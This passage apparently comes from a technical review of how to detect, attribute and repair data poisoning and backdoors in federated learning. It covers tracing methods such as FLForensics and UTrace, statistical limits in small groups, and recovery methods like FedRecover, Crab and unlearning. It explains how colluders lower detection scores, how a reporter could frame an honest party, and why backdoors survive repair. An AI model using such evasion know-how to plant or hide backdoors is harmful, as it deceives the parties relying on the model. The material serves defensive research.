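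Other groups are even smaller. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes how five companies fine-tuned OpenFold3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and the molecules bound to them. Apheris, which supplied the software, lists only four companies for the follow-up project in *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. The Cancer AI Alliance links four US cancer centres, according to its member Dana-Farber. By comparison, Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics with 100 clients, or 40 for the fruit photographs. Rose and colleagues tested UTrace with 10 and 20 data owners, which is closer to the size of these real groups.

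In their risk analysis for MELLODDY, a collaboration between a few established companies, Oldenhof and colleagues considered only companies that follow the protocol but try to learn each other's secrets. They argue that a company has no real incentive to poison a model it needs, because manipulated data can reduce the model's accuracy for that company more than for the others. That argument is weaker for a backdoor, which can leave accuracy almost unchanged, and it doesn't apply to an intruder who has no use for the model.

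### What a high score proves among five parties

Five honest parties with interchangeable data are each equally likely to get the highest influence score. If an investigator already suspects one of five such parties, hospital B, and B ranks first, the result is significant only at the 20% level, because an innocent B would rank first one time in five. Researchers usually require 5% or less, which would take at least 20 parties. Without a prior suspect, the ranking is not evidence of an attack, since some party always ranks first.

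The investigator could also consider how far the top score is above the rest. A common measure is the standardized score, which is a party's distance from the average divided by the standard deviation. But this has a ceiling in small groups. In the most extreme case, one of n parties scores a and all the others score zero:

1. The average is a/n, so the top party is a(n − 1)/n above it.
2. The standard deviation is a/√n.
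3. Dividing the first by the second gives (n − 1)/√n.

The value of a cancels out, so even overwhelming evidence against one party can't raise its standardized score above this limit, which is 1.79 for five parties and 2.85 for ten. A rule that flags parties more than three standard deviations above the average therefore can't flag anyone in a group of ten or fewer.

Colluders lower the maximum standardized score further, because their scores raise both the average and the standard deviation. If k of n parties share the top score and the rest score zero, each colluder's standardized score is √((n − k)(n − 1)/(nk)). For two colluders among five parties, this is 1.10.

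| Parties | Chance that a given honest party ranks first | Highest possible standardized score | Highest for each of two equal colluders | Lead needed over the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 1.50 | 0.87 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 20% | 1.79 | 1.10 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 10% | 2.85 | 1.90 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 1% | 9.90 | 6.96 | 3.4 |

The last column is for a better test, which leaves the suspect out when calculating the average and standard deviation. The column gives the lead, in standard deviations of the other parties' scores, that a suspect would reach in only 5% of groups where every party is honest, assuming honest scores follow a bell curve. The lead has to be larger in a small group because three or four scores give a poor estimate of how much honest parties vary. This test can catch a lone poisoner in a group of five, but not two equal colluders, because whichever one is the suspect, the other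 remains in the comparison group and keeps the lead from exceeding 1.5.

Large groups have the same problem if attackers make up a large share. Twenty equal attackers among 100 clients can each have a standardized score of at most 1.99. But in a group of five, just two parties make up 40% of the group.

FLTracer's rule, which measures distance from the median, has no such limit and can flag two colluders among five. However, it falsely accuses honest parties more often in small groups. By a rough calculation that assumes honest values follow a bell curve, it flags about 8% of honest parties in a group of five, compared with just over 1% in a group of 100.

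Rose and colleagues suggest that tracing the subtler attacks may require more than one misclassified input. Averaging over several inputs would reduce random variation in the scores, but it wouldn't remove consistent differences between honest parties. If one honest hospital has the most photographs with the target label, it may rank first for every input, so ranking first ten times is hardly better evidence of malice than ranking first once.

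### Clusters of at least seven clients

FLForensics doesn't use standardized scores, but its minimum cluster size of seven caused a problem with the fruit photographs. The 40 clients were in groups of four, so the group with many examples of the target label was too small to form a cluster. Jia and colleagues entered every client's scores twice, making 80 points in total and eight for each group. This adds no evidence and has much the same effect as lowering the minimum from seven clients to four.

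The method fails with ten parties and no duplication. In its usual setting, the clustering algorithm doesn't put everyone in a single cluster, so it needs at least 14 points to find two clusters of seven. With fewer, it treats every party as an outlier. FLForensics then has no suspect clusters to calculate its threshold from, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. This is consistent with the earlier watermark test, where the released version flagged none of the ten clients.

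An investigator could enter each party's scores seven times, so that every party forms its own cluster. But the method would then accuse at least one party whenever any party had a positive score, even if all of them were honest. The only protection would be the preliminary check for ordinary mistakes. Jia and colleagues did not test this check in a small group, where each ratio would come from one party instead of being averaged over several.

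### Thresholds from clean models

UTrace compensates for the small number of owners by using reference scores from outside the case. It sets the threshold using clean models, where only about 0.1% of scores should exceed it. An investigator can therefore compare an owner's score with many honest scores, not just those of the nine other owners.

Rose and colleagues standardized the scores, but evidently not against the ten owners in the same case. If they had, four colluders with equal scores could have scored at most 1.16, which honest owners would often exceed. Yet in the BadNets test with four colluders, UTrace flagged 95.5% of malicious owners and almost no honest ones.

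A real group may be unable to set such a threshold, because its members can't see each other's data and so can't be sure that any dataset is clean. They could use public data, but it might not reproduce the differences between the members, and they would need a lot of it. In a group of five, each ordinary mistake provides five honest scores, so it takes 200 mistakes to expect one score in the top 0.1%. Mistakes by the same model also aren't independent, since the same owner may hold the most similar examples each time, so the group would have to train several clean models. Under encryption, each could take weeks to train.

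Rose and colleagues repeated two of their CIFAR-10 attacks with 20 owners, keeping the total amount of poison the same. The table compares the share of malicious owners that UTrace flagged when the same proportion of owners was malicious.

| Malicious share of owners | BadNets, 10 owners | BadNets, 20 owners | Subpopulation, 10 owners | Subpopulation, 20 owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 89.2% | 72.2% | 95.6% |
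| 20% | 99.4% | 83.5% | 63.5% | 89.7% |
| 30% | 99.0% | 70.0% | 47.1% | 79.2% |
| 40% | 95.5% | 43.2% | 24.0% | 60.2% |

The UTrace paper describes the results as similar to those for ten owners, but UTrace became much worse at detecting BadNets and much better at detecting the subpopulation attack. The amount of poison per malicious owner doesn't obviously explain either change. Even when eight owners shared the poison, each had at least 125 poisoned images, well above the 32 examples that UTrace averages. The false positive rate also rose to 0.4% in one subpopulation test, four times the intended rate.

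The rankings changed less. With 20 owners, the mean reciprocal rank was between 0.96 and 0.98 for BadNets, down from 1.0, and at least 0.99 for the subpopulation attack. Since results for the two attacks moved in opposite directions, we can't predict from these tests how UTrace would perform with four or five owners.

### Retraining every possible group

When there are only a few parties, an investigator can train a model on every possible group of them. Five parties, for example, form only 31 groups, counting single parties and the full group. This avoids the main weakness of leaving out one party at a time, which is that it can miss poison supplied by more than one party.

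Suppose hospitals C and D belong to a group of five, and the other three are honest. The pattern of errors across the 31 models shows how the poison was divided:

- If C and D each hold enough poison to plant the backdoor, the error appears in the 24 groups that include either of them.
- If each holds half of what is needed, the error appears only in the eight groups that include both.
- If C is the only poisoner, the error appears in the 16 groups that include C.

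The investigator can also calculate exact Shapley values and degrees of responsibility from these results .

The number of parties limits the strength of a ranking, but the strength of this evidence depends more on the number of models, because the investigator compares models trained with C to models trained without C. If the error appeared in 16 of the 31 models at random, the chance that these would be exactly the 16 that included C is about one in 300 million. Real results would be less clear. For example, a model trained on one hospital's photographs may make the same mistake because it has seen too few lesions, so the investigator should also test each model on the photograph without the dot.

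If at most two of the five parties are malicious, 15 retrainings are enough to find them: five that each leave out one party and ten that each leave out two. In a group of four with an honest majority, at most one party can be malicious, so four retrainings are enough.

For a large model, even five parties may be too many. The OpenFold3 project used 80 H100 graphics processors, 16 for each of five companies, for close to a month. Each company would take part in 15 of the 30 additional runs. If every run took a month, the 30 runs would use 15 times as much computing as the original project. The companies could save time by training each group at the same time as the companies it leaves out, but this would still take 15 months. With ten companies there are 1,023 groups, and the same schedule would take over 42 years.

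The parties would also have to cooperate throughout. According to Apheris, every company in this kind of training has to finish its step before the next round can begin, so one unprepared company stops the whole run. A guilty party could delay the investigation this way, or leave out its poison when the group retrains.

Honest parties may object too, because retraining with small groups weakens the protection of secure aggregation, which MELLODDY used. Oldenhof and colleagues report that an attacker who obtained a single company's update could tell with over 90% accuracy whether that company had used a particular compound. In a group of one, the combined update is that company's own, and in a group of two, either company can subtract its own update from the total to get the other's.

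MELLODDY's design would create another difficulty. The companies trained most of the network together, but each kept a private final layer for its own prediction tasks, and these tasks overlapped little between companies. If the model made a suspicious error on one of company A's tasks, retraining without A would remove the task, leaving no prediction to compare. The investigator could train the shared layers without A and then ask A to fit its final layer, but A's data would still affect the prediction through that layer.

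Even a complete set of results shows only whose data caused the error. An honest hospital with an unusual scanner, like hospital E, could produce the same pattern as a lone poisoner.

### Incriminating a party with a chosen input

Rose and colleagues assume that an attacker controls fewer than half of the data owners. This allows for four malicious owners in a group of ten but only one in a group of four. Two companies with the same parent, or two hospitals that buy data from the same compromised supplier, could break the assumption in the smaller group without conspiring.

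Whoever reports the failure also has a lot of influence over the result. Rose and colleagues assume reporters are honest, and Jia and colleagues leave "strategically crafted" inputs to future work.

Every model makes ordinary mistakes, so a dishonest reporter can pick a real one instead of inventing a failure. Suppose five honest parties are equally likely to rank first for any given mistake, and the results for different mistakes are independent. There is an 89% chance that hospital E ranks first for at least one of ten mistakes. With 100 parties instead of five, the chance is about 10%. A strict threshold makes this harder but not impossible. If each mistake has a 0.1% chance of putting E above the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 mistakes will do so.

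The reporter may not know E's scores in advance but could make a good guess. If E is known for treating a particular condition, a mistake involving that condition is more likely to resemble E's data. The reporter could also alter an ordinary photograph until the model gives it a label that is common at E. FLForensics would start from that input and label as if they came from a real attack.

In small groups, the reporter is often one of the parties. Apheris states that the weights of a model trained in its network belong to the companies that took part. A company with the weights can search for useful mistakes in private, with no limit on attempts. In the encrypted setting that Rose and colleagues describe, users can only submit inputs and receive predictions, so the service could at least limit or record their attempts.

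Cryptographic receipts wouldn't help here, because the reported mistake is genuine. The group could instead ask someone else to collect new photographs with the same suspected trigger and check whether the model also misclassifies those. It could also investigate a random sample of recorded errors alongside the reported one. If E scores high only for the reported input, the case against E is weak.

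A false accusation can also help the real attackers later. Suppose two of five parties are malicious and persuade the group to expel an honest one. The two attackers then make up half of the remaining four, so the group no longer has the honest majority that UTrace assumes.

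## Repairing the model after a party is removed

An expelled party's updates or data still affect the model's parameters after the party is removed. The usual aim of repair is recovery, which means obtaining the model that the remaining parties would have produced without that party. Retraining from scratch achieves this by definition, apart from random variation between runs. Faster methods try to approximate the retrained model.

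### Recovery and suppression

A group could instead suppress only the failure it knows about. The hospitals could train the finished model a little longer on correctly labeled photographs with blue dots, which would probably remove the blue-dot error. But if hospital B had also planted a backdoor that responds to a red dot, that backdoor might survive. Recovery removes both because it removes everything B contributed.

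Researchers usually judge a repair by its test error and its attack success rate. Neither can reveal a backdoor that nobody has discovered, since measuring the attack success rate requires knowing the trigger. A repaired model can therefore match a retrained one on both measures and still contain such a backdoor.

Suppression also requires clean data. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) tested it on MNIST by training the poisoned model further on clean examples. The server needed about 1,000 examples to match the paper's own recovery method, and test error was much higher when those examples had a different mix of digits from the training data. A federated server often has no such dataset.

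### Why rolling back and replaying fail

If the server knew that an attack began in round 800, it could restore the model from just before that round and continue training without the malicious clients. But a misclassified input doesn't show when the poisoning began, only that the final model is poisoned. If the server doesn't go back far enough, the restored model is still poisoned. In the experiments by Cao and colleagues, the malicious clients attacked in every round, so the only clean model was the untrained one.

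Having the server return to that model and replay the honest clients' stored updates doesn't work either, because the clients computed each update from that round's poisoned model. In the earlier one-parameter example, the values 2.3, 2.1 and 1.9 best fit the three clients' data, and the third client multiplies its updates by ten. The table compares the original training with retraining by the first two clients alone.

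| Round | Original model | Stored updates (clients 1 and 2) | Retrained model | Correct updates (clients 1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | +0.3, +0.1 | 2.0 | +0.3, +0.1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | +0.5, +0.3 | 2.2 | +0.1, −0.1 |
| 3 | 2.4 | −0.1, −0.3 | 2.2 | +0.1, −0.1 |

Retraining reaches 2.2 after one round and stays there. Replaying the stored updates moves the parameter to 2.2, then 2.6, then 2.4. The stored updates in round 2 are large because the honest clients were correcting for the attack, which is absent from the replay. When Cao and colleagues tried replaying real updates, the resulting models did little better than random guessing.

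### How FedRecover works

FedRecover, the method that Cao and colleagues propose, adjusts each stored update for the difference between the original model and the recovered one:

estimated update = stored update + H · (recovered model − original model)

FLDetector also uses the rate of change H in its predictions, but FedRecover estimates it separately for each client. The formula is exact if H is the average rate along the straight line between the two models, by the Cauchy mean value theorem. In the example, H is always −1, so the estimate for client 1 in round 3 is −0.1 − (2.2 − 2.4) = +0.1, which is correct.

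For a real network, FedRecover uses L-BFGS, an algorithm that approximates the product in the formula from a few earlier comparisons. In round 2 of the example, the models differ by 0.4 and client 1's correct update differs from its stored one by −0.4, so H is −1. With many parameters, each comparison gives information about H in only one direction, and that information goes out of date as training continues. The server therefore needs fresh updates from the clients periodically.

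On MNIST, where the original training took 2,000 rounds, the procedure was as follows:

1. The server removes the accused clients and restarts from the original untrained model.
2. For 20 warm-up rounds, the remaining clients compute exact updates, which the server compares with the stored ones to estimate H for each client.
3. After that, the server estimates the updates itself and combines them with the original aggregation rule.
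4. In every tenth round, the clients compute exact updates again and the server refreshes its estimates of H.
5. If any number in an estimated update is abnormally large, the server asks that client for an exact update. It sets the limit so that at most one in a million numbers in the honest clients' original updates would exceed it in any round.
6. The clients compute exact updates in the last five rounds.

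Without the fifth step, each client would compute an update in 222 of the 2,000 rounds, or about 11%.

Cao and colleagues tested what each kind of correction contributes. After an untargeted attack on MNIST, test error was 7% with the full method, 37% without the periodic corrections, 26% without the check for abnormal updates and 9% without the final exact rounds. Skipping the estimated rounds and running only the scheduled exact ones raised test error to 61%.

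### What the error bound assumes

Cao and colleagues prove a limit on the distance between the recovered model ŵ and the retrained model w after t rounds:

‖ŵ(t) − w(t)‖ ≤ rᵗ · ‖ŵ(0) − w(0)‖ + aM · (1 − rᵗ)/(1 − r), where r = √(1 − aμ)

Here a is the learning rate, M is the largest error in any estimated update, and μ measures how steeply the loss curves upwards. The first term shrinks to zero as training continues. The second approaches a fixed value, about 2M/μ for a small learning rate. The proof relies on these assumptions:

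- Each client's loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point.
- The error in an estimated update never exceeds M.
- The server uses plain averaging, a sufficiently small learning rate and no check for abnormal updates.
- The server has identified every malicious client.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may not hold for neural networks. The first assumption also makes recovery much easier, because if the loss has a single lowest point, the honest clients can reach it from any starting model and could simply continue training the poisoned one. A neural network's loss has many low points, and further training may leave the model near one where the backdoor still works. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect FedRecover to remove a backdoor from a neural network, and the evidence for the method comes from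 experiments.

### Results and costs

In one MNIST test, 40 of the 100 clients were malicious and the server used Trim as its aggregation rule. Both FedRecover and retraining reduced the backdoor's success rate from 1.00 to 0.01, with a test error of 0.07. FedRecover saved the clients an average of 88% of the work of retraining. It also came close to retraining on three other datasets and with two other aggregation rules.

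The saving depends on how the group would otherwise retrain. Each client processed only one batch of images per round, which made retraining slow. When clients processed 50 batches per round, retraining needed 35% less communication than FedRecover but over 30 times as much computation. Hospitals with powerful computers might prefer to retrain this way, especially as retraining doesn't depend on estimates.

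FedRecover also needs a much larger training record than FLForensics. It uses every client's update from every round, whereas Jia and colleagues saved only every tenth round. FedRecover's record took up at most 200 gigabytes in Cao and colleagues' experiments, but they estimate that it would take up about 100 terabytes for a million clients that each took part in 100 rounds, even with a tiny neural network.

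FedRecover needs each client's individual updates, so it doesn't work under secure aggregation or secure multi-party computation. Owners whose data stay encrypted would have to retrain the model or use approximate unlearning.

### Crab: storing less and rolling back partway

*Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) proposes Crab, which stores less history and usually avoids going back to the start. During training, the server divides the rounds into stretches in which the loss falls by 10%. From each stretch, it selects the 60% of rounds in which the model changed most. From each selected round, it keeps the 70% of client updates closest in direction to the combined update. It therefore stores about 42% of all updates.

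Once the server knows which clients are malicious, it estimates how much they influenced each saved model. It rolls back to the latest model for which their accumulated influence is at most 30% of the honest clients'. The honest clients then resume training from that model. The server keeps each new update's direction but rescales it to the length of that client's stored update from the original training.

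Crab's client selection could cause problems when many clients are malicious. If ten of 20 clients are malicious and dominate the combined update, the 14 clients whose updates the server keeps could include all ten malicious clients and only four honest ones. Jiang and colleagues argue that a malicious client missing from the record probably had a negligible effect. That isn't necessarily true of a backdoor, since an update can plant one without closely matching the combined update.

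Crab comes with a mathematical limit on how far its model can be from a retrained one, but the proof assumes that retraining starts from the same rollback model. If that model already contains a backdoor, both Crab's model and the retrained one could keep it and still satisfy the limit. The last step of the proof also relies on the inequality √a + √b ≤ √(a + b), which is false (for a = b = 1, the left side is 2 and the right side is about 1.41). The word "certified" in the paper's title is therefore misleading, because the proof does not show that Crab removes the attack.

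The experiments used 20 clients and 40 rounds of training. With half of the clients malicious, a backdoor attack on MNIST reduced test accuracy to 46.69%. Crab raised it to 88.11%, compared with 93.28% for retraining. Crab's model therefore misclassified 11.9% of images and the retrained model 6.7%, though Jiang and colleagues describe the gap as only a 5% decrease. The attack success rate fell to around 10%. A clean model would score about the same, because the test counted images that really belonged to the target class, roughly a tenth of the total.

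Crab rolled back to between the fifth and seventh rounds when few clients were malicious, but to the second or third when half were, which is almost the same as starting again. The attack in the MNIST test halved the model's accuracy, which is easy to notice, so the result is weak evidence that Crab can remove a stealthy backdoor.

### Repairing the model with the wrong list of parties

Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover against an untargeted attack, using lists that missed up to half of the 20 malicious clients or wrongly included up to half of the 80 honest ones. In nearly every case, test error was about the same as after retraining with the same list. The exception was plain averaging when the list missed 40% or more of the malicious clients. These results show that FedRecover can imitate retraining even when the list is wrong. A wrong list could still harm the recovered model, because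 retraining with that list also keeps the malicious clients it missed and excludes the honest ones it wrongly included.

According to Cao and colleagues, malicious clients that detection missed do little damage because they can attack only in the few rounds when clients compute exact updates. But in the other rounds the server estimates their updates from stored malicious ones, so the estimates may reintroduce some of the poisoning. The aggregation rule, Trim, may explain more of the result, because it discarded the 20 highest and 20 lowest values for each parameter and at most ten attackers remained. In a backdoor test with the same rule, the attack success rate stayed low even though the missed clients enlarged their updates to compensate for the removed clients.

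Jia and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 model after FLForensics had found 18 of the 20 clients behind an edge attack. The attack success rate fell from 17.4% to 5.6%, and test accuracy rose from 81.9% to 82.8%. The two malicious clients that FLForensics missed may account for part of the remaining 5.6%. Ordinary mistakes may also contribute, because an edge attack targets unusual images that a clean model could misclassify too.

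Retraining can fail completely if the remaining parties still hold enough poisoned data. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) studies this problem for pooled data and proposes removing the trigger's effect from the existing model, using only the poisoned examples investigators have found. This method reduced accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on.

Suppression can therefore work better than recovery when the list of malicious clients is incomplete. If the hospitals have identified C but not D, retraining without C can leave the green-dot backdoor in the model. If they instead use C's poisoned photographs to make the existing model ignore green dots, they also remove the effect of D's poisoned photographs. However, they would need to get C's photographs from C, because a federated server never sees them.

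### What an honest party takes with it

If a group expels an honest party whose data resemble everyone else's, it loses some training data but probably little accuracy. Expelling a party with unique data can seriously harm the model in ways that are hard to see in its overall accuracy.

Suppose the clinic holds 900 of the group's 1,000 photographs of tropical infections, and these infections make up 2% of the test photographs. The model classifies 85% of them correctly with the clinic's data and 40% without it. Accuracy for these patients falls by 45 percentage points, but overall accuracy falls by only 0.9 points. Jia and colleagues gained the same amount of accuracy by removing the attackers they had found. A group that expelled the clinic along with real attackers might therefore see no change in overall accuracy and conclude that the repair had done no harm.

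Better recovery methods can't prevent this loss, because they are designed to reproduce the model the group would have trained without the clinic. The group should measure accuracy separately for each disease and each hospital, and do so before the clinic leaves, because the clinic may also hold most of the test photographs of tropical infections.

If later evidence clears the clinic, the server can run FedRecover again with the clinic included, provided the server kept the clinic's updates and the clinic is willing to return. If the server deleted those updates when it accused the clinic, it would have to ask the clinic for exact updates throughout the retraining.

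### Approximate unlearning as a shortcut

Approximate unlearning has worked poorly against data poisoning. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di et al., 2024) tested eight methods on an image classifier and a small language model. The methods were given every poisoned example and up to a tenth of the computation used for the original training, but none matched retraining across the different attacks.

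Continuing to train on the clean data worked fairly well against an untargeted attack. With 750 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 81.67% to 87.71%, compared with 89.24% after retraining. But it typically failed against targeted attacks, even when overall accuracy was good. A backdoor may therefore remain in the model if a group expels a malicious client and continues training with the others.

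Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two explanations, which they tested on simpler models. The first is that poisoned examples move the model further than clean examples do, so undoing their effect takes more steps. The second is that poisoned examples move the model in directions that clean examples barely affect, so further training on clean data doesn't move it back. If the second explanation is right, an unlearning method needs the poisoned examples themselves, and an expelled client may refuse to hand them over.

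Common tests can make a failed repair look successful. Researchers often check unlearning with membership inference, which predicts from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular example. Most of the eight methods did well on a standard version of this test. Pawelczyk and colleagues then used a more sensitive test, in which they added known random noise to some training images and checked whether the model's gradients still reflected that noise after unlearning. This test revealed traces that the standard one had missed.

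A later comparison, *MUBox* (2025), is somewhat more positive. It found that unlearning has potential for removing poison, but the results depend heavily on the attack's type and settings, even when the model's owner has identified all the poisoned data.

Removing a client's influence without retraining can be much faster, but it can leave most of a backdoor's effect in place. *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) presents HF-KCU, a federated learning method that estimates how the model would change without one client's data, without computing the full Hessian. In a test with one malicious client out of ten, HF-KCU took 4.34 seconds, compared with 31 minutes for retraining. But the backdoor still worked on 71.37% of target inputs, down from 84.35%, whereas retraining reduced the rate to 9.64%. Mahdavi and colleagues recommend HF-KCU as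 a first-line defence before retraining. For a hospital, it would be safer to take the model offline for half an hour and retrain it.

In a separate test without a backdoor, HF-KCU nearly matched retraining on membership inference, with success rates of 0.499 and 0.500. Matching retraining on that test evidently does not prove that a method can remove a backdoor.

The published formula also appears to have the wrong sign. Suppose the three clients in the one-parameter example train honestly and reach 2.1, the average of their preferred values. Removing the third client, whose preferred value is 1.9, should raise the parameter to 2.2, but the formula lowers it towards 1.9. Either the formula contains a misprint or the method doesn't remove the client's influence in the way the paper describes.

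Some unlearning methods come with a formal guarantee that any outcome is at most e^ε times as likely with the unlearned model as with a reference model that never used the deleted data, and vice versa, apart from a small allowance. An ε of zero means the two are indistinguishable. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) tested such guarantees by repeatedly training models on random selections of data, unlearning the selected data and guessing the selection from each resulting model. The more often they guessed correctly, the larger ε had to be.

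In an audit on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, ε was at least 81.5 for continued training on the remaining data and at least 142.5 for a Hessian-based method. The Hessian-based method has a formal guarantee only for convex losses, which doesn't cover neural networks. Two methods whose guarantees do cover neural networks passed the audit.

Passing the audit is weaker evidence than failing it. One of the two methods still scored about zero when Sarmasarkar and colleagues set its target ε to 100,000, which guarantees practically nothing, so the audit may be too weak to detect what remains. The neural-network tests also used ordinary rather than poisoned data.

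### Does a successful repair confirm the accusation?

Retraining without one expelled party amounts to a leave-one-party-out test. If the error disappears, the party's data probably helped cause it, but the party may still be innocent, like hospital E with its unusual scanner.

A repair that removes several parties at once provides even less evidence against each of them. Poison Forensics accused 30 clients in the earlier CIFAR-10 example, and ten of them were honest. Retraining without all 30 should remove the backdoor because they include all 20 attackers, but this would not be evidence against the ten honest clients. The group could return the accused parties one at a time, as in the earlier search for C and D, but this could miss a party that contributed too little poison to plant the backdoor alone.

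FedRecover could reduce the work that such checks require. If each run took 12% of the work of retraining, as on MNIST, ten runs would take the clients about as much work as 1.2 retrainings. Cao and colleagues did not test FedRecover for this purpose, and errors in its estimates could change the result for a borderline input. The group would therefore need to confirm an important finding by retraining in full.

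Suppressing a backdoor provides no evidence about who planted it. If the hospitals train the model to ignore blue dots, the error should disappear no matter which hospital planted the backdoor.
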